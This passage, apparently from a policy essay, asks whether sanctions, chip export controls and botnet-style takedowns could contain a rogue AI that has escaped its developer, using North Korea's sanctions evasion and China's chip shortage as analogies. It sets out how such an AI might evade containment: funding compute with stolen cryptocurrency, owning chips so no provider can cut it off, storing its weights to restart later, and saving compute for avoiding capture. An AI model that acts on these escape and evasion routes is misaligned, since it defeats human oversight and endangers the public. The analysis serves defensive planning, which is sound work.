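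These rates mostly measure whether a government changed its mind, so they are relevant to a country that shelters a rogue AI. Sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time against countries that had been friendly with the country imposing them and 19 percent of the time against hostile ones. The success rate was 47 percent against democracies and 28 percent against autocracies. A hostile autocracy that wanted to keep a rogue AI would therefore be among the hardest targets to persuade.

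Cutting off the AI itself is closer to what Pape calls a strategic embargo, which denies an opponent particular goods to delay improvements in its military strength. This can work without the opponent agreeing to anything. The nearest category in the database is damage to a country's military potential, where Hufbauer and colleagues counted nine successes in 29 cases. Those cases include both world wars, so the count doesn't separate the effect of embargoes from the effect of fighting.

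### How North Korea pays its way

North Korea, a hostile autocracy, has spent two decades adapting to sanctions. The United Nations imposed its toughest sanctions in 2017. Jones's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea’s Economic Recovery* reports that the economy grew 3.5 percent in 2025 and is now larger than it was in 2017, though sanctions still hold it back. The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* reports an estimate that the country has about 60 nuclear warheads.

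When sanctions reduced its ordinary income, North Korea found other ways to get foreign currency. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat* estimates that North Koreans working remote IT jobs under false identities bring in $350 million to $800 million a year. Aris (2026), in *North Korea's sanctions-busting economy books a $22bn windfall*, reports that the country took in up to $22 billion in foreign currency between 2022 and 2025, nearly four times as much as in the previous four years. A group of governments that monitors the sanctions found that stolen cryptocurrency provided about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, according to Protos' *CHART*.

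The biggest theft came on October 29, 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. The sum is almost a quarter of North Korea's 2024 GDP, which DW gives as $26.6 billion.

How much the defenders could freeze depended on what the hackers had stolen. Some of it was digital dollars, which their issuers can freeze in anyone's wallet. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that two issuers, Tether and Circle, froze $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft. The hackers still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. By mid-November, governments and companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion in total, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026).

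The rest of the stolen money moved quickly. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with money reaching a new wallet every 25 seconds. The process was probably ordinary automation with human oversight. TraderTraitor usually sells stolen funds to Chinese money launderers, who then take on the risk that somebody freezes the funds.

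At $2.74 an hour each, $2.4 billion would rent 100,000 H100s for a year, 20 times as many as a rogue AI with LockBit's income could afford. An AI would still have to turn the cryptocurrency into money that a cloud company accepts, but VOA reports that North Korea converted everything it stole from Bybit in 2025 into ordinary currency. A company can cut off rented chips remotely, as it can digital dollars, but chips that the AI owns are more like bitcoin, which no company can freeze.

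Gaps in enforcement helped North Korea too. CYFIRMA's *North Korean Cyber Crime as a Statecraft Tool* (2025) reports that Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea also had less to lose than most countries because its economy was already isolated. *Enforcement Gaps and Sanctions Resilience*, by Wan Mahadi, Tan and Govindasamy, lists this long isolation among the reasons why tougher American pressure between 2017 and 2020 failed to end the country's nuclear program.

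### Botnets that came back

Police and technology companies have often taken botnets apart, only to see their operators rebuild them:

- **TrickBot.** In October 2020 Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the botnet's 69 main servers. The operators tried to add 59 new ones within days, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. TrickBot still survived into 2022.
- **Emotet.** Police from eight countries seized its servers in January 2021. It returned in November, about ten months later, partly by installing itself on computers that TrickBot controlled.
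- **Qakbot.** The FBI removed it from computers around the world in August 2023, after finding more than 700,000 infected machines. Microsoft saw a small new campaign in December, less than four months later.

These operations did real damage, and ten months without Emotet spared many potential victims. But the operators still had their software and their skills, so they only had to find new machines. A rogue AI with a stored copy of its weights would be in the same position. Microsoft's experience with TrickBot suggests that defenders should expect to continue their operations after the first day, as the bombers did at Leuna.

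### Chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it there legally until the government tightened the rules a year later.

The controls have held back China's computing power, as Huawei's small output shows. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

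The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. The best open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. Without the controls, the gap might be smaller or Chinese companies might be ahead. They have also had help from smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation of American models.

The shortage also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to use fewer chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which was no better on most tests. To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own code for moving data and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for that task. An earlier DeepSeek model had cut the memory needed to store conversations by 93 percent compared with its predecessor.

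The controls explain at most part of these savings. Much of the difference arises because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama 3.1 is dense, and American companies were also working on efficiency. But DeepSeek published its methods, so a rogue AI short of chips could use them for free. Denying chips to one opponent may therefore reduce the number of chips a later opponent needs.

China's shortage was also mild compared with the one defenders would want to impose on a rogue AI. Olson's point about limits matters here, since China still had plenty of compute for its most important work.

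### How computing power compares

The table compares the two German cases with a rogue AI that has escaped its developer.

| Condition for success | Ball bearings, 1943 | Fuel, 1944 | Compute for an escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No good substitute | No, other bearings often worked | Yes, for tanks and aircraft | Partly, because it needs chips but can learn to use fewer |
| Small stocks | No | Yes, gone in about six months | Yes if it rents, no if it owns chips |
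| Wide coverage | About half of production | Every major synthetic plant | No, with tens of millions of H100e in use |
| Sustained pressure | No, a four-month gap | Yes | Possible, but expensive across many countries |
| Opponent needs it soon | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Substitution may be the most worrying of these, because a rogue AI might find ways to do the same work with far fewer chips, whereas German engineers had no prospect of building tanks that used a tenth of the fuel. If the hardware needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an AI that lost 90 percent of its chips could do the same work again after about two years.

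Whether the AI has a reserve depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. Computation can't be stored for later, so an AI that rents has no reserve once the provider cuts it off. An AI that owns its chips is better off than Germany was, because running chips doesn't use them up.

A rogue AI's possible sources of compute are much harder to cover than Germany's fuel supply was in the Second World War. Germany had 13 main synthetic oil plants, while the world has enough AI chips to fill about six million eight-chip servers. Coverage would be easier if the AI needs a large cluster, because there are few of those and defenders could watch them closely.

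Olson's argument is unexpectedly good news for defenders, because the uses that the AI would give up first may be the ones that concern them most. In an invented example, an AI has 1,000 chips and uses 100 to manage its servers and avoid capture, 300 to earn money and 600 for research. If it loses half of them, it will probably protect its income and its safety, leaving only 100 chips for research. A 50 percent cut in compute would then reduce its research compute by 83 percent. Germany, by contrast, took supplies from its farms to protect the weapons production that the Allies wanted to stop.

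### An opponent that doesn't have to eat

Blockades of countries work partly by making people suffer, which Pape and many others consider a poor way to change a government's policy. According to VoxEU, suffering often makes people more willing to put up with shortages. A rogue AI has no population to go hungry or get angry. Compute controls would mostly inconvenience companies and researchers on the defenders' own side, who would have to prove who they are or wait longer for chips. This could make the controls unpopular well before they hurt the AI.

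A rogue AI may also be able to wait out a shortage of chips, whereas Germany could not wait for fuel in 1944 because enemy armies were advancing from both sides. The AI could leave a copy of itself on a disk and arrange for something to start it later, when the same work needs fewer chips.

Waiting has drawbacks for the AI, however. A stored copy earns nothing, its accounts may close, and the security flaws it relied on may be fixed before it returns. Other AI systems would also have improved. An AI that expected to fall far behind them might decide to act early, when a shortage of chips would hurt it most. If it expected waiting to help it, defenders would have to keep up their controls for years without any sign that they were still needed. Governments aren't very good at this. The panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea lasted 15 years and ended while the country was still building warheads.
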